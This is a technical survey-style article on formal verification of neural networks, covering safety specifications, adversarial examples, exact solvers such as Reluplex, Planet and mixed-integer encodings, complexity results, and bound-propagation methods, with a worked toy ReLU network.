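# Formal verification of neural networks for safety and robustness, and why perception models are hard to verify

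## What a verifier is asked to prove about a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement, or to find a case in which it fails. Hardware designers and developers of security protocols have long relied on it. Since 2010, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, the trained functions that now recognize images and speech and help steer cars. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, including inputs that nobody has tested.

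Verification is possible because a neural network, however opaque, is a fixed arithmetic computation. No programmer wrote it line by line, but Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it still follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does, so in principle we can reason about it in the same way.

### Networks, input sets and safe sets

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation, to each number that results:

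layer(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and the whole network f is the composition of all the layers. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, and the verifier has access to all of them. The most important activation in this field is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which turns a negative number into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Another common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Convolutional networks, which are often used for images, need no separate definition because they are networks of this kind with many weights fixed at zero and others sharing a value.

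Now let X be a set of inputs and S a set of acceptable outputs, the safe set. The verification question is:

Is f(x) in S for every x in X?

Together, X and S are the property, or specification. For a braking controller, X might contain every combination of speed and distance within some range, and S might contain every command that brakes hard enough. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call X the precondition and S the postcondition.

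Verifiers usually try to prove a property by searching for a counterexample. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact meaning of the query language that many of them share. A query lists constraints on the inputs and outputs, and the verifier looks for an input that meets them all. To prove a property, the user therefore writes down X together with the *violation* of S. "Satisfiable" then means that a counterexample exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that none does, so the property holds.

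Some requirements compare two runs and do not fit the simple form. Bollig's examples include a loan network that must treat alike two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender, and a small network that must agree with the larger one it replaces. Such queries must refer to two copies of a network or to two different networks. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows this directly, whereas users of the first version had to merge the networks into one file first.

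### Three possible answers

A verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside S), or stop without an answer because it ran out of time or its method is too coarse to decide.

A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a *complete* verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that gives up on every problem is sound, but adding completeness takes much more computation. Many verifiers compute a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain the network's exact outputs. If this set fits inside S, so do the true outputs, and the property is proved. If part of the set lies outside S, the cause may be a real violation or only an imprecise estimate. Running the network on the suspicious input can expose a false alarm, but the verifier still has no proof and must refine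 its estimate or give up.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. The verification problem is NP-hard, and the known exact methods can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a practical tool has to sacrifice soundness, completeness or the assurance of finishing in reasonable time. According to the paper, early tools often kept both soundness and completeness and accepted that a run might not finish in reasonable time, while later ones commonly gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

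Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so a proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the program on the chip. Roy and colleagues make this gap explicit. Whoever writes a query must declare the variables as "real", and in doing so accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as it actually runs.

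### Why testing cannot settle the question

One bad input disproves a claim about all inputs, but testing can prove the claim only if it covers every input, and there are too many to try. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 grayscale image can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, there are already 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about road tests for cars, which can at best give a statistical bound on failures.

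A statistical bound might be good enough for failures that turn up at random, but a deliberate attacker searches for them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained networks on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, then used an optimizer to look for the smallest change to each image that would alter the answer. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made one network with two hidden layers misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Even when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, the network classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that these *adversarial examples* sit in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image will rarely hit.

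An adversarial attack is thus much better than random noise at finding counterexamples, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) soon gave a simple and fast way to generate them. An attack is still only a test, because although a successful one disproves the property, a failed one doesn't show whether no counterexample exists or the search missed it. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) accordingly matches testing to random corruption of the data and verification to deliberate attacks.

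### Local robustness, and a small example

Adversarial examples also gave the field its favorite property. Take one image x₀ whose correct class c is known. *Local robustness* is the property that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of x₀. If the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the input set is a box around the image:

X = all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

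S = all score vectors in which the score of c is higher than every other score

The radius ε (epsilon) is often given in units of 1/255 of a pixel's range, which is one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Other distances are also used, such as the Euclidean distance or the number of pixels changed, and give X a different shape.

This property is convenient because S is easy to write. The image already has a label, and "the score of c is higher than every other score" is a short list of linear inequalities, so no formal definition of a cat is needed. However, the result covers only one image and its immediate surroundings. Meng and colleagues note that too small a radius makes the result uninformative, while too large a radius includes images for which a different answer would be reasonable. A global version would require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same answer.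 Girard-Satabin and colleagues call it intractable to verify, and a classifier that gives more than one answer on a connected input space could not satisfy it anyway, because inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, especially local robustness.

Real networks are too big to follow by hand, so a toy network is useful. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

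h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

X is the square of all permitted inputs, and S is the set of all y up to some limit. The question is whether any input in X makes y exceed that limit. At (0, 0), the output is 0. At (0.5, 0.2), the neurons give 0.7 and 0.3, so the output is 1. Even if ten thousand more points stayed under the limit, that would not prove that every point does. Each neuron can be on or off, giving four combinations, and y is a linear function of x1 and x2 within each one. Such a network is called *piecewise linear*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang work through a slightly larger network with the same first layer.

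### From a robot arm to ReLU networks

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) introduced the first verifier and used it to check a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons with sigmoid activations. An output counted as safe if it was within 35 cm of the center, the robot's safe range of motion. The network was good by ordinary standards, with a typical error of 2.4 cm in cross-validation and a worst error of 12.3 cm. Yet the verifier found joint angles for which the output was more than 55 cm from the center, over 20 cm outside the safe range. The tightest range it could guarantee was 57.5 cm to either side.

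Pulina and Tacchella's method enclosed the sigmoid curve in a staircase of boxes and shrank the boxes whenever a counterexample turned out to be a false alarm. Smaller boxes were more precise but slowed the solver. For one easy property, making the boxes a hundred times finer raised the solver's time from 0.13 seconds to about 27 hours. Adding the false alarms to the training data and retraining the network reduced the guaranteed range to 45 cm. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey, calls this work the seminal contribution.

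The discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 made robustness a security problem as well as an engineering one, and Meng and colleagues report that research on it grew explosively. Meanwhile, many applications of deep learning had adopted piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the tool Planet, argued that the 2010 approach scaled only to small networks and that piecewise-linear networks needed a specialized method. Reluplex, another such specialized tool, appeared the same year. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues credited the early successes to exploiting piecewise-linear structure, but considered the methods still far from handling realistic networks.

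### Two restrictions and a claim about perception

One restriction on the classic methods is that they need piecewise-linear activations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that an exact solution is possible when the network and the constraints on its inputs and outputs are all piecewise linear. This restriction applies only to exact methods, since Pulina and Tacchella proved a property of a robot-arm network with sigmoid activations.

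The other restriction is that somebody must know the safe set S in advance. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) presents a method that computes the exact set of outputs a ReLU network can produce from X, then compares that set with S. For a robot arm, physical limits determine S. For a network that classifies photographs of animals, S would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show dogs, and Bollig remarks that if people could write one, they probably would not need the network.

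That difficulty leads to the claim that formal methods of this kind have not been applied to *perception models*, the networks that turn raw sensor data such as camera images or lidar into a statement about the world. Girard-Satabin and colleagues came close to this claim in 2019, writing that "formally verifying perception remains uncharted." *Generate and Verify* (2020) stated that most of the properties one would want from a perception system cannot be formally specified, apart from local robustness and related properties. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) made the milder claim that formal methods had succeeded for decision-making and control but were challenging to apply to perception.

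Verifiers had already been applied to perception networks by 2019. That year, Girard-Satabin and colleagues reviewed proofs of local robustness for image classifiers. They called broader guarantees uncharted, such as a proof that a car's network detects every pedestrian in any image containing one. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reported an attempt to verify a perception network developed by Audi, using the layers close to the output, but obtained no safety proof for some input conditions. More recent work, including *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), verifies camera-based controllers by replacing the camera with a learned model. Still, the claim that nobody has proved what users most want to know about perception networks is hard to dismiss.

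### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers every network of a stated class. For example, Bollig proves that the verification question is decidable for ReLU networks, which means that a procedure exists that always ends with the right answer. That procedure may still take longer than a human lifetime. Similarly, a proof that an algorithm is sound doesn't rule out bugs in the code that implements it.

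The annual VNN-COMP competition runs many verifiers on a shared set of problems to compare how fast they are and what they can solve. The results are good evidence of what current tools can do with the networks in that set, but weaker evidence about other networks. Researchers use separate tests to check whether a verifier's answers are correct, giving it problems whose answers they already know. One false "proved" shows that the verifier is unsound, but many correct answers do not show that it is sound, just as testing a network on many inputs does not show that it is safe on all of them.

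Experiments on image networks often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness at a stated radius. This figure applies only to the network, test images and radius used, and it can fall steeply as the radius grows. A statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof because it limits how often failures occur on inputs from a stated distribution but doesn't rule them out.

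Only industrial case studies show whether engineers working on a real product could write down a property worth proving and had the resources to prove it. One success shows that this is possible, but it provides little information about the rest of the machine. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, thought it unrealistic to believe that anyone would ever verify all parts of an autonomous system.

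## Exact verification of piecewise-linear networks

Exact verifiers are sound and complete. They work because a piecewise-linear network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and standard algorithms can analyze a linear function completely.

### One linear program for each case

A ReLU has two *phases*. It is on when its input is at least zero, where it passes the input unchanged, and off when its input is at most zero, where it outputs zero. Once every ReLU's phase is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a linear function. The phase conditions are also linear, so finding the largest output for one choice of phases is a *linear program*, the task of maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

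The toy network from the previous section has h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Its two ReLUs give four cases:

| h1 | h2 | Conditions | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
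| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2. If the safe set is "y is at most 2", four small linear programs prove the property for every point in the square. If it is "y is at most 1.9", they give the counterexample (1, 0).

Checking every case separately is impractical because a network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of phases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Many combinations never occur for any input in X, and a verifier can rule out many others together. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking cases one by one.

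### Reluplex: repair before splitting

The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear programs, keeps a current value for every variable and adjusts the values until each one lies within its bounds. It has no way to express max(0, z). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended it by giving each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and letting the pair temporarily break the rule f = max(0, b). The procedure runs as follows:

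1. Start with values that satisfy all the linear equations, ignoring the bounds and the ReLUs.
2. If a variable is outside its bounds, move it back and adjust other variables so that the equations still hold. If no adjustment can do this, the current case has no solution.
3. If all the bounds hold but some pair breaks the rule f = max(0, b), repair it by changing b or f, then go back to step 2.
4. If the same pair has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case with that ReLU on and another with it off.
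5. Stop with a counterexample when all the bounds and pairs hold, or with a proof when every case has failed.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs with inputs b1 = x and b2 = −x and outputs f1 and f2, and the network output y = f1 + f2. The goal is to find an input that puts y between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too low. Reluplex raises y to 0.5 and raises f1 to 0.5 to keep y = f1 + f2 true. All the bounds now hold, but b1 is still 0, so f1 is not the ReLU of b1. Reluplex corrects this by raising b1 to 0.5, which changes x to 0.5 and b2 to −0.5. The second ReLU is already correct because f2 is 0. The search ends at x = 0.5 without splitting a ReLU.

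Reluplex also deduces tighter bounds during the search. If it derives that a ReLU's input must be positive, that ReLU is on in every remaining solution and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, these deductions often settled the rest. If the deductions produce a contradiction, Reluplex can identify which earlier split caused it and undo several splits at once.

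To test the idea, the Reluplex paper compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the solvers answered none of the queries, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi's logs showed that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting and ran out of time whenever it couldn't. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the solvers handle proofs, which require ruling out every case. In harder experiments on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, one property took about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible on/off combinations of 300 ReLUs.

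The algorithm is sound and complete, but Katz and colleagues' program does not have that guarantee because it used floating-point arithmetic for speed. The program checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps, which they acknowledge increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee soundness.

### Planet: search over phases

Ehlers built the verifier Planet (*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*) around a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The solver guesses one value, derives what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In Planet, the variables are the phases of the neurons.

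Before each new guess, Planet checks whether the phases chosen so far can still lead to a solution. It does this with one linear program in which the undecided ReLUs are only approximated. If an undecided ReLU has input z between l and u, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. The triangles contain every input-output pair that the real ReLUs can produce, so if the linear program has no solution, no way of completing the partial choice of phases has one either.

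In the toy network, each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so the last inequality becomes h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two ReLUs gives y ≤ x1 + 2, so before any guess, the linear program shows only that y is at most 3. Suppose the query asks whether y can reach 2.5. Planet adds this constraint to the linear program and recalculates the bounds on every neuron. For y to reach 2.5, x1 must be at least 0.5, so neither ReLU's input can be below −0.5. The triangles shrink to fit the new bounds and give y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. Planet has therefore refuted the query without guessing any phases. On larger networks, the bounds usually stop tightening before the query is settled, and Planet has to search over phases.

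Planet also supported max pooling, a common operation in image networks that passes on the largest of several values. Reluplex did not support it directly. In Planet, a pooling node's phase is determined by which input is largest, so a node that pools four values has four phases.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A third approach hands the whole problem to an existing optimizer. A *mixed-integer linear program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided ReLU a variable a that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, four inequalities then describe its output h exactly:

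h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

h ≥ z

h ≤ u·a

h ≥ 0

For l = −2 and u = 2, as in the toy network, they become:

h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

h ≥ z

h ≤ 2a

h ≥ 0

When a = 0, the last two inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The first only repeats that z is at least −2. When a = 1, the first two force h to equal z, and the fourth requires z to be at least 0. The third only repeats that z is at most 2. Either way, h = max(0, z).

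To find the toy network's maximum, we write these inequalities once with z1 = x1 + x2 and once with z2 = x1 − x2, then have the optimizer maximize h1 + h2. The four settings of a1 and a2 are the four rows of the earlier table. The optimizer first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, rather than trying all four settings. Adding the first and third inequalities then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the top edge of Planet's triangle, so the optimizer's first bound on y is again 3. It then fixes the variables to 0 or 1 one at a time and discards any branch whose bound rules out a better answer than one already found.

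The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but the choice of bounds greatly affects speed. Tjeng and colleagues used fast interval arithmetic first and turned to slower linear programs only for neurons whose phase was still undecided. Neurons found to be always on or always off needed no variable a. On one network for handwritten digits, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced l and u with a single symmetric bound, −M and M, as some earlier encodings had done, the average rose to more than an hour. With the tighter encoding, the verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that would alter the network's answer.

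### Reusing refuted cases

A verifier that has refuted one combination of phases can often reuse the reason. Suppose the query is whether the toy network's output can reach 1.5. With both ReLUs off, y is 0, so the verifier can record the rule "h1 is on or h2 is on". If the search later turns h1 off, the rule forces h2 on. In SAT solving, such a rule is called a *conflict clause*. A clause that mentions k out of n undecided ReLUs rules out 2^(n−k) combinations, so short clauses rule out many more than long ones.

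Planet shortens its clauses with elastic filtering. When a partial choice of phases fails, Planet lets the constraint for each chosen phase loosen by an adjustable amount and solves a linear program that minimizes the total loosening. Phases whose constraints needed no loosening did not contribute to the failure found in that run. Planet then makes the constraint that needed the most loosening strict again and repeats the process, which isolates a smaller set of conflicting phases. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, builds its whole search around learning clauses from conflicts.

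Until recently, verifiers threw these clauses away at the end of each query, even though users often run many similar queries on one network. To find the largest safe radius around an image, for example, a verifier must try a series of radii. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the clauses for later queries. They prove that this is sound when the new query's input set and set of forbidden outputs both lie within the old query's, because a combination of phases with no solution under the old conditions can't have one under stricter conditions. Clauses learned at a radius of 0.1 therefore remain valid at 0.05, but the reverse may not hold. In Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reusing clauses made verification up to 1.9 times faster on tasks that included finding safe radii and identifying which input features were enough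 to determine the network's answer.

Other verifiers turn refuted branches into inequalities, called *cuts*, that apply everywhere in the search. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes two such methods. If a branch with ReLU 1 on and ReLU 2 off has been refuted, BICCOS adds a1 − a2 ≤ 0, where each variable is 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Only the refuted on/off setting violates this inequality. PICID, which Marabou uses, identifies the choices that caused a refutation from its proof.

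Both methods need a branch to fail first. Davis and Wu also look for useful facts before the search begins, by fixing each undecided ReLU on and then off and quickly calculating bounds. If one phase turns out to be impossible, the other must hold. If one phase forces the phase of a second ReLU, they record the implication. In the toy query for y ≥ 1.5, this would reveal that turning h1 off forces h2 on, before the search had tried the case with both off. The recorded implications can also shorten cuts, because a cut can leave out a phase that its other phases already imply. Adding the method to Marabou and to α-β-CROWN, a verifier based on fast bound calculations, proved up to 34% more instances free of counterexamples. Even with these gains, exact search still takes exponential time in the worst case.

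### Why no method can be fast on every network

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. An *NP-complete* problem is one of the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that ReLU verification is NP-complete, where "yes" means that a counterexample exists. They argued for hardness by converting *3-SAT*, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network.

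A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can calculate the formula:

not A = 1 − A

A or B or C = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − C)

The ReLU in the second line keeps the result at exactly 1 even when two or three of the values are true. A final neuron adds up the results for all m clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the total can reach m. It can if and only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

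One gap remains, because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, such as 0.4. Katz and colleagues added a small group of ReLUs that was meant to confine each input to values near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it does no such thing and accepts every value from 0 to 1. They replaced it with

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

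which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that it could always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used the phases instead, since a linear program can then find the input. The theorem survived, and their version covers every piecewise-linear activation.

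Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. It also remains NP-hard when every weight and constant is −c, 0 or d, for any positive c and d. Verification becomes a linear program if the ReLUs are replaced with activations that pass their input unchanged, according to Bollig's lecture notes.

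Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed that verification remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons, provided that the network can be deep. They also studied a network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, much as a controller repeatedly acts on a system it has just changed. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, it is undecidable whether the output ever enters a given region, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

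Having few inputs makes exact verification only somewhat easier. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear regions, so one can verify it by listing its regions when d and h are small. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this approach is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

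*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not, in general, make exact verification easy. The difficulty of examples built from logical formulas therefore does not always depend on an exact arrangement of weights that real training would never produce. The proof starts from formulas with m clauses that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every choice of values. Telling these two kinds apart is also NP-hard. Each formula is then turned into a network whose largest output is m/60 above the safety limit for one kind and at least m/60 below it for the other.

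Both this margin and the combined effect of the noise on all the weights grow in proportion to the size of the formula, but if the noise is small enough, its effect almost never exceeds the margin. For weights between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, the correct answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise, whatever the starting network, would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

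### What hardness means for trained networks

Assuming the usual conjectures about computation, these theorems imply that every exact method must be slow on some networks, but not that a particular trained network is one of them. Soltanalian states that his result does not predict how long a verifier will take on networks trained on real data, and that polynomial-time methods may exist for networks with special structure, including those with few unstable neurons.

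An unstable neuron is one whose phase can vary within the input set, and only these neurons create cases. Sälzer and Lange's proof implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of piecewise-linear neurons stays below a fixed limit, since a verifier can then try all their phases. The same reasoning applies when a network has many ReLUs but quick calculations can show that all except a fixed number of them are stable. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on networks for handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

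| Network | Training method | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional | for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |
| One hidden layer | for provable robustness | 500 | 298 | 312.4 s |

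The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took nearly 40 times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 ReLUs took longer than the one with 48,064. The number of unstable neurons explains much of this but not all, since the slowest network had slightly fewer than the large convolutional one. The quick bounds also never ruled out any of the nine wrong digits in advance for the slowest network, compared with almost seven on average for the large one.

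Developers can therefore make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, though this may reduce its accuracy. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified small color photographs. Their verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images, and no exact method had previously handled a network near that size. But the network had been trained for provable robustness at a radius of 8/255, and it misclassified 73% of the unaltered images.

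Verification time depends as much on the input set as on the network. A larger radius lets more neurons change phase, so a verifier may finish quickly at a small radius and not finish at a larger one. Hardness results explain why better engineering will not remove this problem entirely, but only experiments can show the radius at which it begins for a given network.

### Which activations fit

Exact methods can handle any operation made of finitely many linear pieces. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) works out the cases for several alternatives to the ReLU. The leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so it still has two cases. Hard tanh and hard sigmoid replace a smooth S-shaped curve with a sloping line between two flat ones, so each has three cases.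 The unit step jumps from one constant to another.

| Operation | Cases per neuron | Suitable for exact methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling, skip connections, batch normalization after training | 1 | Yes, with no splitting |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, unit step | 2 | Yes |
| Hard tanh, hard sigmoid | 3 | Yes |
| Max pooling over k values | k | Yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh, GELU | no finite number | No |
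| Softmax, attention | no finite number | No, except for a softmax at the very end of a classifier |

Max pooling needs only a small addition to the mixed-integer encoding. Tjeng and colleagues give each of the k values being pooled its own 0-or-1 variable and require exactly one of these variables to be 1, which marks the largest value. If bounds show that one value can never exceed another, the first can be left out of the comparison.

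A sigmoid has no straight segments, so a linear program can only approximate it, however finely a verifier divides its input range. Exact reasoning about sigmoid and tanh also involves the exponential function, and Bournez and colleagues note that whether an algorithm could always settle such questions depends on contested hypotheses. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the exact complexity for smooth activations as an active area of research. The problem becomes easier if the verifier may be slightly imprecise. Bournez and colleagues consider problems in which either some output comes within δ of the forbidden region or every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Telling these two cases apart is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and GELU networks with layers of at most six neurons, which puts the approximate problem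 in the same complexity class as exact ReLU verification.

*Softmax* turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. When softmax is the last step of a classifier, a verifier can skip it and compare the scores directly, because the highest score also gets the highest probability. Ehlers notes that developers often remove it before deployment.

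*Attention*, the central operation in transformer networks, is not piecewise linear. It uses softmax inside the network, where the exact probabilities affect everything that follows. It also multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and such a product is not piecewise linear even without the softmax. A vision transformer therefore does not meet the restriction on activations, whereas a convolutional image classifier built from ReLUs and max pooling does. Whether an exact verifier will finish on such a classifier depends on the network's size and number of unstable neurons.

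## Verification by bounding, and its extension beyond piecewise-linear networks

A bounding verifier first calculates limits that the network's output cannot cross. It splits the problem into cases only if those limits are too loose to prove the property, whereas an exact verifier works through cases until none is left. The limits must be valid but need not be exact, so the method does not require piecewise-linear activations. This allowed verifiers to be extended to sigmoid networks, attention and small language models.

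### From intervals to lines

*Interval bound propagation* replaces every number in the network with a range. The toy network computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2) and y = h1 + h2. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Computing these ranges takes little more work than running the network twice.

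Ranges for the class scores can be enough to prove a classification. In an example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the two scores lie in [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], so the second class scores higher for every input in the set. If the second range is [0.15, 0.4], it overlaps the first and the proof fails, even though the network may be robust.

The toy network's true maximum is 2, half the interval bound. h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). The interval bound adds these two maxima, even though x2 can't be 1 and −1 at the same time.

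*Linear bound propagation* avoids much of this error by recording how each neuron depends on its input. It encloses the activation between two lines. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output h, the lines are

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the ReLU's graph and is the top edge of the triangle that Planet uses. The lower line, αz, can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because αz is then at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. A stable neuron is already linear and needs no approximation.

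In the toy network, the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1, and adding the two lines gives y ≤ x1 + 2, as it did for Planet. The x2 terms cancel, which does not happen in interval arithmetic, so the bound on y falls from 4 to 3.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron with one of its lines, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, neurons with positive coefficients get their upper lines and those with negative coefficients get their lower lines. The result is a linear function A·x + c that is never below the true output. Over a box of radius ε around x₀, its largest value is

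A·x₀ + ε(|A1| + |A2| + …) + c.

For the toy network, A = (1, 0), x₀ = (0, 0), ε = 1 and c = 2, which again gives 3. Before drawing the lines, the verifier must compute l and u for every unstable neuron. It does this by treating each neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are the best-known versions of this method. Researchers generally regard them as equivalent on ReLU networks, although Shi and colleagues point out that the two use different bounding lines for sigmoid and tanh.

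*Zonotopes* are a related approach that works forwards. A zonotope writes each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. In the toy network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. On the range from −2 to 2, a ReLU's output always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so

h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

where e3 and e4 stand for the approximation errors. The sum is y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit matches the linear bound, but the lower limit is worse than the 0 that intervals give. To compare two class scores, the verifier subtracts one zonotope from the other before calculating a range, so that the symbols they share can cancel.

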